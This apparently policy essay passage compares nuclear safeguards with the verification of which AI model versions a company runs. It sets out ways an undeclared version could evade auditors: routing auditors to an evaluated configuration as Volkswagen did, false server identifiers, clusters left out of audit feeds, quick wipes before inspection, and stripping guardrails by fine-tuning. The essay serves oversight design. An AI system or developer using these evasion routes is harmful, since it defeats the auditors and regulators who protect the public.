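An AI company could create a similar third group by listing its public models and its reduced-refusal variants but leaving out "research" models that staff also use for ordinary work. A cluster that runs a restricted version on some days and the public model on others would pose the same problem as the Tarapur plant, because an auditor who sees only the restricted days can't tell what crossed over on the other days. Robertson and Carlson want India to give up the provisions that allow mixing and to put the sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous safeguards. A company would do the equivalent by listing every model that staff can reach and no longer sharing clusters between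 restricted and public versions.

### A copy leaves nothing missing

The nuclear comparison is weakest for theft. If an engineer copies Heron 2 Test to a private drive, the original file and its hash don't change, so every manifest check still passes. The only evidence is a record that somebody read or moved the file, and that record may be incomplete.

The best remedy is to keep the weights in as few places as possible and monitor for copies leaving. Scher and Thiergart think a promising way to monitor all use of a model is to keep its weights inside one data centre and monitor that data centre closely. This does not address copies that left before the controls began.

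An auditor also cannot confirm that a company has deleted a model. When OpenAI encrypted Internal Model 1 after the attack on Hugging Face, an outsider could have checked that a particular copy was encrypted, but checking that copy could not show that it was the only one. The auditor would have to rely on storage searches, old access logs and a signed statement from the company.

### One version can become another in minutes

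Nuclear experts use "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to turn its civilian material into enough material for a bomb. Baker writes that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. A country with only ordinary reactor fuel needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant to produce it, and inspectors have a chance to notice the plant.

Breakout is much quicker for an AI model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so anyone who controls the classifiers could turn one into the other by changing the settings. Fine-tuning takes longer but is still cheap. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that even companies that invest heavily in safety can give few assurances, because fine-tuning can easily and cheaply remove a model's guardrails.

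A company can protect the tools that make these changes. It can require two approvals for any fine-tuning job that starts from released weights and for any edit to a classifier, and it can set its servers to load only approved configurations. These controls stop working once someone takes the weights elsewhere.

An auditor also can't treat the ability to make a restricted version as a breach, because every developer of a powerful model has that ability. But the auditor can report how many people could make one and how long they would have before an alarm went off. A regulator would learn more from reading that four engineers could do it and would have about ten minutes than from reading that the two versions were separate on June 30.

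### Skills that pass between versions

A model's skills can pass to another version without anyone moving the weights. Anthropic's February inventory included internal models that produced training data and scored answers for training. Developers can also distil one model into another. Engineers reuse code between projects, and a tester who learns a new jailbreak remembers it after losing access to the model.

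Banning all transfers of data from test models would make the public model less safe. Suppose Heron 2 Test writes 20,000 answers about dangerous chemistry, which the company needs to train the filter that protects the public. Six months later, an engineer looking for chemistry data finds the folder and adds it to the training data for Heron 3. If the company had approved the engineer's access to both projects, an auditor checking access grants would find no violations, even though Heron 3 may have learned what the company wanted to keep from the public.

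Every dataset should be labeled with the identifier of the configuration that produced it, and the training system should reject material from restricted versions unless someone has approved that use. But labels can disappear when a person rewrites the material or when it reaches the internet. For example, OpenAI's long-task model published a method on GitHub, and later benchmark entries cite it. No label inside OpenAI could have tracked the method into those entries.

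Evaluators therefore have to test each new model for dangerous skills even if all the access records look perfect.

### Volkswagen's emissions test

A product can also pass a test in a configuration it doesn't normally use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the emission controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software by the time Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

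The laboratory readings were accurate, but only for a configuration that drivers rarely got. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

An AI developer could similarly send an auditor's requests to the evaluated version and everyone else's to another. Testing through ordinary accounts is like driving a car on ordinary roads, although such tests can miss a version that receives only a small share of requests. The researchers could buy or rent a car, as anyone can, and drive it where they liked, but outsiders can use an internal model only on the developer's terms.

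### A clean result goes out of date

In June 2026, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the IAEA's board that inspectors had not visited Iran's most sensitive sites for a year. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the agency could therefore draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material that it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The agency didn't need evidence that anyone had moved the uranium, because its earlier measurements were too old to support a conclusion.

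The IAEA sets "timeliness goals", which determine how often and how intensively inspectors need to check declared material (IAEA, 2025). AI auditors need something similar, with the interval based on how fast a version can change. An auditor might reasonably check the training records of a finished model once a year. Classifier settings and routing rules can change in minutes, so a clean result in the morning is weak evidence that the system is still compliant that afternoon.

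### Whether AI has a dividing line

Klyman and Piliero think the nuclear comparison fails at a more basic level. They argue that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so inspectors have a clear line to check for. AI has no such line, in their view, because a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

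Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives an example from arms control. The Soviet Union's SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, but a treaty with the United States banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share their most important part, but an inspector can't tell which one a server is running by pointing an instrument at it.

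This objection holds for the weights, but it does not rule out separation. India's breeder reactors can make both electricity and plutonium, so whether a reactor counts as civilian or military depends partly on what the country declares. An AI company can similarly list the exact configurations it has cleared and the uses it has cleared them for, but it is difficult to prove that the company keeps to that list.

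The usual reply to the objection is that software has to run on physical hardware. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control computing power, because few countries make the necessary chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, inspecting AI hardware would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. He is writing about industrial-scale training on specialised chips, which is much easier to inspect than a small variant of an existing model.

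### Counting computing power

Compute accounting applies the bookkeeping used for nuclear material to chips. An inspector counts the chips in a data centre. The company keeps a register of what each chip did, and the inspector checks a sample of the entries, for instance by re-running some of the work. The inspector then adds up the unexplained chip-hours and works out whether they are enough to break the rules.

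Suppose Heron's developer has 100,000 chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The company accounts for 99% of these hours, leaving 720,000 unexplained. If training a new frontier model takes 20 million chip-hours, the inspector can be confident that the company did not secretly train one on these chips that month.

But suppose the fine-tuning for Heron 2 Test took 30,000 chip-hours. Running it on 16 chips all month takes another 11,520, for a total of 41,520. The unexplained hours would be enough to create and run 17 such variants. As in the plutonium plant, a small percentage error in a large operation can be enough to hide something dangerous.

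Changing a classifier's settings takes almost no computing power, so it wouldn't show up in records of computing use. Limiting the connections between groups of chips wouldn't reveal it either. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits promising because they stop the groups from training a large model together while still letting each group run a model that answers users' questions, but that model could be an uncleared version.

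Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspections would cost about the same as or less than the nuclear material inspections that countries already accept. Methods for checking what the chips did are less mature, and they need either computers that both sides trust or tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of device in under two years, but they thought most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research.

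Compute accounting is worth developing to detect secret training runs, but a company shouldn't offer it as proof that it has no undeclared variants.

### Inspecting without notice

Unannounced visits make it riskier to run an undeclared deployment from time to time. If it runs on a random one day in ten and an inspector makes 12 random visits a year, the chance that at least one visit coincides with it is:

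*1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%*

An inspector can catch a deployment in progress only by recognising it before someone stops it. OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research job in at most 35 seconds. That speed is good for safety, but it also means that a dishonest team could clear its servers before the inspector reached them. Nuclear inspectors can take samples from surfaces because traces of uranium remain after someone has moved the material. A model that has stopped running leaves traces only if the company's systems recorded them.

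An inspector should therefore obtain the logs before arriving, ideally from write-once storage that the company can't change, and then compare them with the machines. Companies can permit such visits in an audit contract without any new technology. The main drawbacks for companies are the staff time required and the risk of exposing secrets, since an inspector who can look anywhere may see unreleased models or customers' data.

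### Auditing continuously

In a continuous audit, each server automatically sends the auditor the identifier of its current configuration and the number of requests it has handled, so the auditor no longer has to be there at the right moment. If an identifier isn't on the cleared list, the auditor gets an alert within minutes. This would monitor model versions much as cameras and seals monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits.

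The system has to include every server, and the servers' reports have to be true. A company could leave a cluster out of the feed or program a server to report the wrong identifier. Hardware attestation would make reports harder to falsify, but it wouldn't reveal a cluster left out of the feed.

Someone also has to answer the alerts, and an outside auditor could dismiss a warning just as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face. Round-the-clock staffing costs far more than an annual visit, and the feed would be an attractive target for hackers. A company could start with its few restricted versions, where alerts would be rarer and more serious. Engineers already have the hashes, write-once storage and signing chips for a small system, but not a way to manage attestation across an entire commercial service.

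### Employees as evidence

An employee may know about a deployment that appears in no log, and a single engineer with the server's address can disprove a company's claim that its inventory is complete. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, noting that both have strong precedents and can help verify many kinds of claims. These methods could also partly replace the intelligence tips that nuclear inspectors rely on.

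A lack of reports about an undeclared model is much weaker evidence that none exists when few people would know about it. Suppose each person who knows about such a model has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 98% if 200 people know, but about 22% if only 12 do. Separation that limits a dangerous version to a few people therefore also reduces the number who could report it.

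Legal protection also has gaps. California and Illinois protect employees who manage safety risks, but an infrastructure engineer who notices an unlisted server may not be covered. Companies can extend the same protection to all staff and contractors and let them contact the auditor without telling a manager. This costs little compared with new hardware, and companies can do it immediately. A company still has to investigate mistaken or malicious reports, so the auditor should treat each report as a lead and check it against server records, storage and other witnesses' accounts.

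Whistleblowing may also become less useful as AI agents take over more of the work. If three engineers and several hundred agents run an undeclared deployment, only three people may witness it.
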